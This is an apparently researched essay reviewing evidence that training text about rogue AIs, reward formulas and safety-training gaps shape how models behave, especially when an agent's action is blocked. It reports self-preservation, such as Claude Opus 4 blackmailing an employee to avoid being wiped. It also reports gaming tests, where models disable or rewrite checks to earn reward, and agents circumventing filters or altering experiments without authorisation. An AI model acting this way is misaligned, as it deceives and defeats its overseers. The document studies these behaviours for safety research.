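Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, warned in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) that training a model on text that predicts or depicts misbehaviour by AIs could make it more likely to misbehave. This is called self-fulfilling misalignment. Turner told the publication Transformer that many forms of misconduct seen in models closely match earlier predictions online. That could be because the predictions were good, because researchers look only for what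 they expect, or because the predictions helped to cause the behaviour. He still calls the idea "pretty hypothetical".

In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argues that developers leave the assistant's character badly underspecified, so a model has to fill in the rest from other sources. On this view, safety researchers who keep writing about AI turning against humanity supply some of what is missing.

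Another pseudonymous writer, janus, replied that transcripts of earlier AI models influence later ones more than any discussion of future risks does. As an example, janus gave Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. If developers penalise a new model for mentioning Sydney, it may learn to hide the resemblance but keep the traits. At least one model has reportedly picked up a persona from transcripts. According to Transformer, Anthropic found that during training Claude 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own published experiments, and Anthropic had to take extra measures to remove it.

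### Counting rogue AIs in fiction

*Position* (2024) cites a study by Saffari and colleagues of the 134 top-rated science-fiction films on IMDB. The films had 108 AI robots, 74 of them humanoid. The study describes a common plot in which people look down on an AI that is self-aware and wants to survive, and the AI then threatens humanity. Its figures cover the robots' shape and intelligence but not how many rebelled, so they don't show how typical AI rebellion is in these films.

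Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, come closer to counting how often fictional AIs behave well or badly. They asked a language model to list works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision, and to recall those decisions from memory. The list had 824 works, 95 of them science books. Human raters then judged a sample of the decisions, along with alternatives that the model had made up. The fictional AIs' own decisions matched the raters' views 21.2% of the time.

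That figure comes from 51 questions about six works, including *The Terminator* and *2001*, and from three raters. It does not measure the share of fictional AIs that behave well. Bad decisions also don't always involve escaping control. When the model labelled the reasons for bad decisions across 13,058 moments in 783 works, the most common label was misinterpreting orders, at 14.8%, compared with 5.1% for self-preservation. The model also incorrectly recalled that Skynet, the military system in *The Terminator*, launched its missiles to preserve life on the planet. In the film, Skynet saw humans as a threat to itself.

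Even a perfect count of works would not show how much such text a model learns from, because people write thousands of reviews, summaries and jokes about a famous film and hardly any about an obscure one. Sermanet and colleagues' results also show that a model can learn these stories without adopting the characters' judgement. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the same answer as the raters for 79.4% of the possible decisions when asked only whether each was desirable.

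### Changing what a corpus contains about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of Turner's idea in pretraining. They compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training on longer and better documents. The models differed in what their training data contained about AI:

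- The unfiltered model had ordinary web text.
- The filtered model had the same text with most discussion of AI removed.
- The third model had ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AIs misbehave, making up about 1% of its training tokens.
- The fourth had ordinary text plus a similar amount in which AIs behave well.

To measure the effect, Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 scenarios based on AI safety literature. Each scenario offers an AI two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers would want. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. Of these scenarios, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts, and the team generated thousands of synthetic documents about situations like each of these. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.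 The models responded to every scenario in eight formats, with the options in both orders.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, unmatched questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly changed these answers. Documents about misbehaving AIs had a small effect, and none on the unmatched questions. Documents about well-behaved AIs had a very large effect, which carried over to the unmatched questions. The latter often describe an AI that considers the misaligned action, explains its appeal and then rejects it, so a model trained on them has practically seen the questions worked through. The unmatched questions are a fairer test, though the same model wrote them in the same style.

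The comparison between the unfiltered and filtered models is the most informative about ordinary web text, and the 14-point gap on matched questions is substantial. Some of the gap may come from the unfiltered model's preference for one answer position, which was the strongest among the models. A model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50% when averaged over both orders. The unfiltered model's preference was modest, so it probably accounts for only a little of the gap.

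The filter also removed far more than stories about rogue AI. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, but its blocklist included "OpenAI", "large language models" and "transformer", the standard design for language models. It also flagged any document that combined a word such as "robot" with a word such as "dangerous". Technical terms like "machine learning" were among the most frequent triggers. Tice and colleagues designed the list to catch all 230 examples of misbehaving AIs and similar conflicts in a labelled sample while flagging less than 10% of the corpus, so the 9.30% partly reflects the limit they chose. The corpus must contain much less rogue-AI fiction than that, and their method can't separate the fiction's effect from that of news about chatbots.

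### Articles worked better than novels

When Tice and colleagues posted an early draft for comment, one reader guessed that much of the effect came from the similarity between the questions and the synthetic documents. The reader was surprised that more general stories about good AIs had helped so little. Tice and colleagues replied that the stories contained perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how the AI should behave.

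Tice and colleagues had tried two collections of fiction during mid-training. One contained 5,219 public-domain works, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a cheerful and loyal AI companion. The other had 28,872 stories about a virtuous being named with a newly invented token. Both collections did much worse than the synthetic articles. One possible reason is that fiction has a low density of relevant material, since most of a novel is plot and scenery, but Tice and colleagues accept that the main reason may be how closely the articles matched the questions. A third possibility is that models this small cannot generalise from a kindly fictional companion to an AI that could deceive its developers.

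No one seems to have run the reverse experiment with novels about murderous AIs. If the density explanation is right, these novels should also have a weak effect for their length, and a short essay on how an AI might evade its monitors could matter more than a film script. AI safety writing would then be more likely to cause trouble than Hollywood films, although there is less of it.

### After post-training

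Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same post-training, first fine-tuning it on 2.15 million conversations and then training it on pairs of better and worse answers. They also trained versions that received the synthetic documents only late, either during mid-training or in an extra billion tokens at the end. These versions received about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as the models that received them throughout.

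The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the matched questions. The last two columns compare post-trained models without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) and with the prompt "You are an AI assistant."

| Training data | Before post-training | After, no system prompt | After, told it is an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
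| AI text filtered out | 30.9 | 30.8 | 31.4 |
| Misaligned-AI documents throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 26.8 |
| Misaligned-AI documents in mid-training only | 67.2 | 44.6 | 46.8 |
| Misaligned-AI documents at the very end | 73.5 | 45.7 | 47.5 |
| Aligned-AI documents throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 12.4 |
| Aligned-AI documents in mid-training only | 6.0 | 24.2 | 20.2 |
| Aligned-AI documents at the very end | 0.9 | 15.2 | 14.4 |

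Surprisingly, the model in the third row, which had seen misaligned-AI documents throughout pretraining, ended up choosing the misaligned action less often than either the unfiltered or the filtered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that learns early what bad behaviour looks like may be easier to train out of it, and they cite similar findings about toxic text. But this model had already begun choosing the misaligned action much less often at the start of mid-training, while it was still receiving misaligned-AI documents at the same rate as before, and they could not explain why. They trained only one model per condition, so the result could also be a quirk of that run.

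Models given documents about misbehaving AIs late in training chose the worse option well over 50% of the time before post-training, which a preference for one position can't explain. After post-training, they still did so about ten points more often than the unfiltered model. The same pattern held on the unmatched questions. Depictions of misbehaving AIs can therefore make a model choose worse, and ordinary post-training does not always undo the effect. But the stories and essays already on the web are spread throughout pretraining, so the third row is the closest comparison for them. Tice and colleagues' results give more reason to worry about a developer putting a lot of such writing into a late, carefully chosen training mix than about what is already on the web.

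The last column is a rough test of the proposed mechanism. Telling the unfiltered model that it was an AI assistant raised its rate by about six points, but telling the filtered model the same thing hardly changed its rate. That would be expected if the unfiltered model had learned unflattering things about AI assistants and the filtered one had not. Other rows fit less well. The prompt made no difference to the model trained with misaligned-AI documents throughout, and it cut the rate of Meta's Llama-2 7B, tested for comparison, from 44.1% to 29.6%. Llama-2's post-training may have taught it more about how an AI assistant should behave.

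Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and the rates mostly stayed the same. This was a revised experiment; their early draft had reported that harmless training like this undid much of the benefit of post-training. But the aligned-AI documents did not protect against emergent misalignment. All four main models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips.

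### From a two-choice question to a refused download

These scenarios are very different from the analyst's agent's situation. They cover deception, flattery, power-seeking and deliberate underperformance, and only some involve a restriction. In one of the closest, an AI discovers a flaw that would let it copy itself to a server outside its developers' control, and it can either exploit the flaw or report it. Even this scenario does not resemble an ordinary job that has just failed with an error message.

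A larger difference is that every question spells out the misaligned action. The hopeful argument is about what an agent will think of proposing, and a model that picks the bad option from a list might never have come up with it. Conversely, a model that always chooses to report the flaw may still get a package past a filter, because after several failed commands the next one looks like more troubleshooting rather than a moral choice.

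Tice and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their models were too weak to use tools or work through long tasks, and each answered in a single turn. They used their computing budget on several small models instead of one capable model, and left out the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use. The safety examples in their post-training were mostly about refusing harmful requests, so they had little to do with the misconduct in the questions. The questions are also easy for current models. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would.

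Some readers of the early draft doubted that the method addressed the real danger. One argued that it would hide the early signs of misalignment without removing the cause, because more power helps an agent achieve almost any goal, whether or not the agent has read about this. This is close to Yudkowsky's worry about planners that search every strategy, and testing small models with two-choice questions cannot settle it. Another reader pointed out that filtering removes most of what a model could learn about which AI actions people consider wrong. If a filtered model later found a way to cheat by chance during training, it might be worse at recognising and correcting the cheating. Tice and colleagues agreed that they would not recommend filtering out AI text, and said that adding good examples worked better.

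### Does post-training swamp the stories?

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed with most of nostalgebraist's essay but not with the claim that writing about misalignment does much to bring it about. He imagines a model with only two possible characters, one good and one bad. More discussion of misalignment might shift their relative odds by a couple of bits, or about a factor of four, but post-training then favours the good character by many orders of magnitude. If post-training favours it by a million to one (an invented figure), the extra discussion raises the odds of the bad character from one in a million to four in a million.

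One reply to Hubinger, drawing on nostalgebraist's argument, was that many different characters would behave well throughout training. Post-training does not select between them, so the factor of four remains unchanged among these characters. For example, one might stop when a download is refused and another might not. If post-training contained few blocked actions, what the model had learned about AIs beforehand could determine which of the two it became. The reply depends on post-training leaving such gaps, which developers can try to close.

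AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about AI escaping control, so it has an obvious interest in whether such stories affect models. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that Claude behaves much more like the assistant its developers trained than like the Terminator. It notes that the effect of Anthropic's synthetic documents about reward hacking mostly disappeared after realistic post-training. The group expects one more story to make very little difference, and thinks such text matters only when it is very prominent in training and little later training counteracts it.

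Tice and colleagues' results partly support the AI Futures Project. Documents about misaligned AI did the most lasting harm when they came late in training, which is one way of being prominent. But the ten-point difference survived fairly standard post-training, so "little later training" may cover more cases than the AI Futures Project had in mind. The group also suggests that, if the worry is right, developers could train a model on a million stories about cooperative AIs. The results with rewritten novels suggest that articles would be more effective than stories for the same number of tokens.

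### Human characters count too

*Story Imprinting* (2026) gives a reason to doubt an assumption behind all of this, that a model learns how to be an assistant mainly from text about AIs. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another and no AIs appear. In 100 of the stories, the helper gives good advice until the other person insults him, and then gives subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. The fine-tuned model did this too, giving harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. After training on the harmless stories alone, the figure with rude users was 0.9%. In one conversation about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, the model first gave safe advice and then, after an insult, recommended bypassing the breaker.

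The model copied some characters more than others. In another experiment with Kimi-K2.6, an open model, helpful characters began talking about bees when told not to do something, and dismissive characters began talking about crows. Averaged over versions with the animals swapped, the model picked up the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When a system prompt made the model dismissive, it picked up the dismissive characters' habit more often than the helpful characters'.

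Fine-tuning on a few thousand stories is much more concentrated than anything in pretraining, so the percentages are weak evidence about the effect of ordinary fiction. If the preference for similar characters also holds in pretraining, however, forum advice may be more of a concern than HAL 9000. HAL is an AI, but he is also a killer, and a polite office agent has little else in common with him. The agent is far more like the patient administrator who explains on a forum how to turn off a proxy check. The administrator usually has the right to turn it off, but the agent may not. The experiments in *Story Imprinting* did not include stories about restrictions, so whether a model would pick up the habit of turning off checks from such people remains untested.

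## How post-training strengthens or weakens the inherited tendency

Suppose a base model has learned from forum threads to turn off a proxy check when a download fails. An agent built on that model may do this more often than the base model, or almost never, depending on what its developers reward in post-training. For reinforcement learning, a standard formula relates the agent's probability of doing this to the base model's under idealised conditions.

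### What a reward does to a starting probability

Let $\pi_0(a\mid x)$ be the probability that the starting model takes action $a$ in context $x$, and let $R(x,a)$ be the reward for that action. Developers look for the new policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[R(x,a)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how heavily the penalty counts. (In the first section's KL formula, the same letter stood for the base policy.)

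*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero gives

$$R(x,a)-\beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}+1\right)+\lambda=0,$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(a\mid x)\propto\pi_0(a\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,a)}{\beta}\right).$$

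The new probability is the old one times an exponential function of the reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Physicists call this the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language-model researchers largely rediscovered it on their own.

If the reward for circumvention is 1 higher than for every other action and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of circumvention rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. They fall by the same factor if the reward is 1 lower.

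| Probability of circumvention before training | After, if it earns 1 more | After, if it earns 1 less |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 99.98% | 1 in 88,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% | 1 in 220 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.02% | 1 in 2.2 trillion |

An agent in the middle row would look almost perfectly safe before training and could circumvent most blocks afterwards. In the first row, even a strong habit from the forums nearly disappears if developers reliably penalise it. The prior changes little when the reward barely distinguishes between actions. An advantage of 0.01 raises the odds by only about 10%, and under the formula the odds do not change if training never includes refused downloads.

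Training can only reinforce actions the model tries, so in practice it may never reinforce very rare ones. If a model met 100,000 refusals in training and circumvented one in 10,000, it would do so about ten times. At a rate of one in 100 million, there is a 99.9% chance that it would never do so. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a training method that relies on this effect. Without the method, a model trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks discovered a way to fake its tests, which it then used in 49.8% of responses. Making the model less likely to try the trick suppressed the cheating and kept the gains in accuracy.

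In an unfamiliar situation, though, a model's prior for circumvention may not be as low as its training text suggests. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* considers an ideal imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about how trusted people act, favouring simpler ones. Each hypothesis has a slightly longer variant in which people act the same way until some unprecedented event, then do whatever maximises reward. If the variant needs $\Delta$ extra bits, it keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight, however much data is collected before the event. Real language models only approximate such an imitator. But Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model, also tended not to rule out simple behaviour, and an agent trained with a penalty for departing from Mixtral's behaviour exploited this.

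### Paying for the chart, however the agent got it

Suppose that developers do not check how the agent got the package, so that a finished chart earns 1 and anything else earns 0, again with $\beta$ at 0.1 and invented starting probabilities:

| Action | Reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and report, or ask permission | 0 | 90% | 0.04% |
| Permitted alternative | 1 | 9% | 90% |
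| Circumvention | 1 | 1% | 10% |

The permitted alternative is nine times as likely as circumvention both before and after training, because the two earn the same reward. But after training the agent almost never asks, and it circumvents ten times as often. If the company had no approved copy, only circumvention could produce the chart, and the same training would raise circumvention from 1% to over 99%. If a reviewer withheld the reward from charts made by circumvention, the probability of circumvention would fall to about 1 in 200,000.

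A small amount of cheating in fine-tuning examples can make models much more likely to learn to cheat during later reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and its test in another, and rewarded anything that passed the test. A model could solve the puzzle or rewrite the test to accept any answer. Six of the eight open models never learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned those models on 15,599 transcripts from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, about 1.2% of which contained cheating, and repeated the reinforcement learning. The models still hardly ever cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but several learned to do so within 100 training steps. Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating in 96.3% of its answers.

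The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B disabled the test almost every time, which was one of o4-mini's tricks. Qwen2.5-3B, which had discovered cheating without any examples, changed the puzzle's target number instead. However, Llama3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero even after the same fine-tuning, so a few bad examples do not always lead to cheating. All the examples came from the task the models were later trained on, and hacking text makes up a far smaller share of a pretraining corpus.

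Zhang (2026) found less change in a preregistered experiment, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, which trained coding models on 250 tasks with about three tests each, few enough that some wrong programs passed and earned the reward. The rate of wrongly rewarded programs reached its long-run level within the first few steps and did not grow over 400 steps. The models had already produced the same wrong outputs before training. Zhang concludes that training selected existing errors and probably taught no new way of exploiting the tests. But these errors looked like honest mistakes, and the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so a larger model that can recognise a weak test might behave differently.

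*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the mixed results. The researchers trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. Under the formula, wrong answers would have remained 12.8% of the rewarded ones. When the checker accepted a different wrong answer for every problem, the share fell to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer throughout, the share averaged 16.0%, but ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes that answer more likely on others, while each rejection makes it less likely. Large training steps could also amplify even a wrong answer that worked only once.

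By analogy, training should reinforce a method that gets past blocks in many environments, such as switching off whatever check has failed, more than a trick that defeats one particular filter. That may be why programs that cheated by having the expected answers written in eventually dominated training in *SimHack* (2026). Among programs that passed only the example tests, they had been much rarer than faulty attempts, which were fairly common. Writing in the answers works on any problem whose tests the model can see, whereas a faulty program passes only by luck.

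### Whether reinforcement learning can add anything new

If reinforcement learning can only amplify what a base model already does, a model with no tendency to circumvent could not acquire one from reward. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave the best-known evidence for this view. It compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning, and counted a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

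Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. When Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 problems it rarely solved, they found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. They concluded that training had made some existing lines of reasoning more likely and dropped others. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, could add new ones.

Later work supports both sides. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the untrained model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed the distribution of outputs but not the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. By contrast, *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a family of programming puzzles that a model never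 fully solved in 128 attempts but always solved after staged reinforcement learning.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers measure and train. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that models learned to solve some new ones but lost the ability to solve others, so the total number solved can hide real gains. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) likewise found that models could forget easy problems as they learned hard ones. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning widened the range of problems a model could solve when applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint. When the model had already been fine-tuned on worked solutions, it only became more reliable on problems it could already solve.

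*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports a real expansion for agents that use tools. The agent searched for facts to answer questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first. Out of 100 questions, the trained agent solved five that the starting model had failed in all 64 attempts, and lost one. This is weak evidence, because a split at least this lopsided would occur about 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. On mathematics problems that were not part of the training, the agent gained three and lost three. Zhai and colleagues attribute the improvement to reweighting strategies that the starting model already had.

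These experiments often treat a behaviour as missing if it does not appear in a few hundred attempts, which is a weak test for a safety concern. A model that circumvents once in 10,000 refusals has about a 97% chance of not doing so in 256 attempts, so it would seem to lack the behaviour. Yet with $\beta$ at 0.1 and an advantage of 1, the formula raises its circumvention rate to 69%. Since base models know many ways past a restriction, amplification alone could produce an agent that circumvents often. The debate would matter more for a model trained on a corpus without such text, because reward might then have to teach circumvention from scratch.

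### Claude 4 and the gap in its safety training

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of a developer tracing an agent's misconduct to its pretraining prior. It used fictional scenarios to test whether models acting as agents would do something seriously wrong to reach a goal or avoid shutdown. In one, an agent that handles company email learns that it is about to be wiped and that the employee in charge is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a summary for general readers, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

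In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for behaviour such as blackmail. Training meant to make the model helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded it. Training for other abilities might have generalised badly. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that the model fell back on its pretraining prior. They now think the gaps were largely responsible, because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat without tools, whereas the blackmail scenario has the model act as an agent.

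Several results fit this explanation. Misconduct did not increase during further reinforcement learning, as it should have if the rewards were encouraging it. In a scaled-down version of Anthropic's safety training, it fell slightly and levelled off early. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acts as an AI in such a story would, especially when nothing ties it to the Claude character shaped by safety training. The rate was still quite high under the name Claude, so the character did not reliably prevent misconduct.

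They then tried to close the gap by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of conversation. The table gives the model's average rate of misconduct across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI declines to misbehave in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
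| An AI declines and explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of the right action, in scenarios very like the tests, had surprisingly little effect. To get answers that included reasons, the team added instructions about ethics, honesty or deference when generating the examples, then deleted those instructions before training. Data in which the AI gave advice worked just as well with far fewer tokens, although the dilemmas were a human's and the AI had no tools. The quality of the advice data was crucial. Misconduct was 19% when the team left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave).

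The advice data is also the part of this work most similar to a refused download. The user in these conversations could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. In one example, a security architect for a power grid complains that staff must approve any automated defence affecting more than 10% of the network, and asks how far to raise the limit. The model declines to choose a number. It offers a permitted alternative, suggesting ways to make approval faster, and explains its reasons.

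Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the prior by training a base model, before any chat training, on synthetic documents discussing the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The 65% is for a model with only light chat training, so it isn't comparable with the 22% above. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

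The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training used environments designed to make the model harmless and included no tasks that reward a finished chart regardless of method. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training encourages it. Jose and Stastny used synthetic documents to try to contain the effects of cheating and failed, which is a reason to take that limit seriously.

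Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in these tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to near zero partly because it was trained on similar scenarios, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from that training. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) later introduced new simulations in which several newer Claude models blocked or altered an experiment without authorisation, though they told the team.

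### How much of it came from fiction

Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes Anthropic as attributing the blackmail mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The technical account says more tentatively that the model most likely learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction.

The experiments give only indirect support for this. Adding good stories reduced misconduct, but no run removed the bad ones. Good stories could help by showing a character who thinks through a hard decision, even if the bad ones had done no harm. The advice conversations, which were not stories about AI, also reduced misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features of the stories mattered.

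The experiment with names has a similar limit. It shows that the model behaves worse when it is less attached to the Claude character, but not where the worse behavior came from. It may have come from safety researchers' own scenarios, or from ordinary fiction about people, in which a character who is about to lose everything and discovers an enemy's affair often uses it against them. Tice and colleagues came closer to testing this by filtering AI text out of pretraining, but their filter also removed a lot of text that wasn't fiction.

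Even if fiction did cause the blackmail, a scenario with a threatened AI, a secret and a deadline has little in common with a refused download. Troubleshooting threads probably have more influence on how an agent responds to that kind of refusal. Stories about admirable AIs might not help there unless some of the AIs also accept it when a command is blocked.

The finding about gaps carries over more easily. Safety training on chat did not reliably generalize to agents with tools, so training an agent to refuse harmful requests may not affect how it behaves when a filter blocks its own harmless request. Developers can address this with fairly little effort. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to existing safety exercises, without making the tools useful for the task, and saw a small but significant improvement in their tests.

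### Drifting back under further training

Post-training might also wear off. A company that adapts an agent to its own work usually trains it further, and this could bring back habits that the original developer had suppressed. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that language models are "elastic" and tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. (This is a different team from the one that scraped CTF write-ups.)

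One theory treats a model as a compressed form of all its training data. Under this theory, training on new data worsens the model's fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size, much as a stiff spring stretches less than a loose one under the same force. If the pretraining corpus were a thousand times larger than the safety data, what the model learned from the safety data would degrade a thousand times as fast as what it learned in pretraining.

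Ji and colleagues tested whether models resist being changed by fine-tuning. They fine-tuned three Llama models, saving copies along the way, then trained earlier copies on the outputs of later ones and later copies on the outputs of earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier outputs produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. In another experiment, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers were safer at first, but lost that safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. The effect was stronger in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in those with more pretraining.

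The second experiment shows that a small amount of opposing data can undo safety training, but the researchers were deliberately teaching the models to be unsafe, so ordinary further training might not have the same effect. The theory also leaves out the order of training, although text used late in training can have far more influence than its quantity suggests. Some safety training has lasted. Tice and colleagues' models mostly kept their behaviour after fine-tuning on harmless questions and code, and the improvements at Anthropic survived reinforcement learning that pushed in the same direction.

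The content of the new examples therefore seems to matter more than further training itself. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on the elasticity theory, finds that the most damaging examples are those furthest from what the safety-trained model would have predicted. Suppose a company fine-tunes its agent on records of its administrators fixing technical problems. Most of the records would probably do no harm. The few in which an administrator switched off a filter to get a download through would be furthest from what an agent trained to leave filters alone would predict. If those records omitted that the administrator was authorized to do this, the agent could relearn the forum's habit from them.

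## What agents do when an action is blocked

Several teams measured in 2026 how agents respond when a restriction blocks them. Their misconduct rates range from under 0.01% to 100%, and both extremes come from the same model. The teams counted different acts and divided by the number of tasks, runs, single responses or blocks. Only the rate per block gives the probability that a blocked agent will circumvent the restriction, and few of the tests report it.

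### Persistence behind a firewall

A test called Boundary-Bench comes closest to the analyst's refused download. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) used it to run twelve coding agents on 89 command-line tasks under three security policies. The loosest policy restricted nothing, the middle one removed administrator rights, and the strictest also made system folders read-only and limited outgoing traffic to 205 approved domains and the agent's model provider. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, which appeared as ordinary error messages. The researchers all work for Accomplish AI, which funded the study.

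On 82 of the tasks, the researchers confirmed that a solution was still possible under the strictest policy. Each agent tried each task three times, which gives 2,952 runs per policy:

| Outcome | No restrictions | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

The agents hardly ever gave up quickly, but this doesn't show how often they stopped and reported a block. An "early stop" is a failed run that finished among the fastest tenth for its task, so an agent that worked for an hour and then honestly reported that the network had refused it would be counted under "wrong solution". The results include no cases of asking permission because the agents had no user to ask.

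Davidovich and colleagues had complete records for 2,051 runs under the strictest policy, and 675 of those included at least one denial. Network access was denied in 500 runs, an average of 10.5 times each, while runs that hit a limit on administrator rights averaged only 1.4 such denials. The difference may arise because an agent that is refused one website can try many others. Five tasks produced half of the denials, so a typical run probably had far fewer than ten.

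One task needed a statistics package whose usual archive the network blocked in 31 of 36 runs. The agents tried other copies of the archive until they found the package in an approved operating-system repository. Because the policy allowed that repository, getting the package there was not circumvention. Almost every task had a permitted route like this, and the network restriction alone made only one task impossible.

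The researchers read 200 transcripts from two tasks in which GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, ran in Codex, the company's coding tool. The strictest policy had roughly tripled the median cost of a run, and they attributed 97% of the increase to workarounds, in which the agent left the blocked path and built its tools from source code or found substitute data. These workarounds added expense but were not a security problem.

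None of this rules out circumvention. The restrictions were designed to withstand it, so an attempt would have failed and would presumably have been counted as a denial, just like an innocent second try at the same website.

The remaining seven tasks would have been more revealing if the test had scored what agents did rather than the final state of the machine. In these tasks, the policy forbade something the task required, such as installing a program in a read-only folder, and agents met a denial in 67.8% of runs. The only good response was to stop and report, but an honest report earned the same zero as a failed attempt to break the restriction.

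### A route marked "do not use"

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave three coding agents small programming jobs designed so that an observer could tell these responses apart. Each job offered a forbidden shortcut. In one set, the approved address for sending data refuses the request, and the documentation describes an old route, marked "do not use", that would finish the job. In another, the agent's access token does not work, but the agent can reach a more powerful token, in a file the job does not require, and an administrative command that destroys data.

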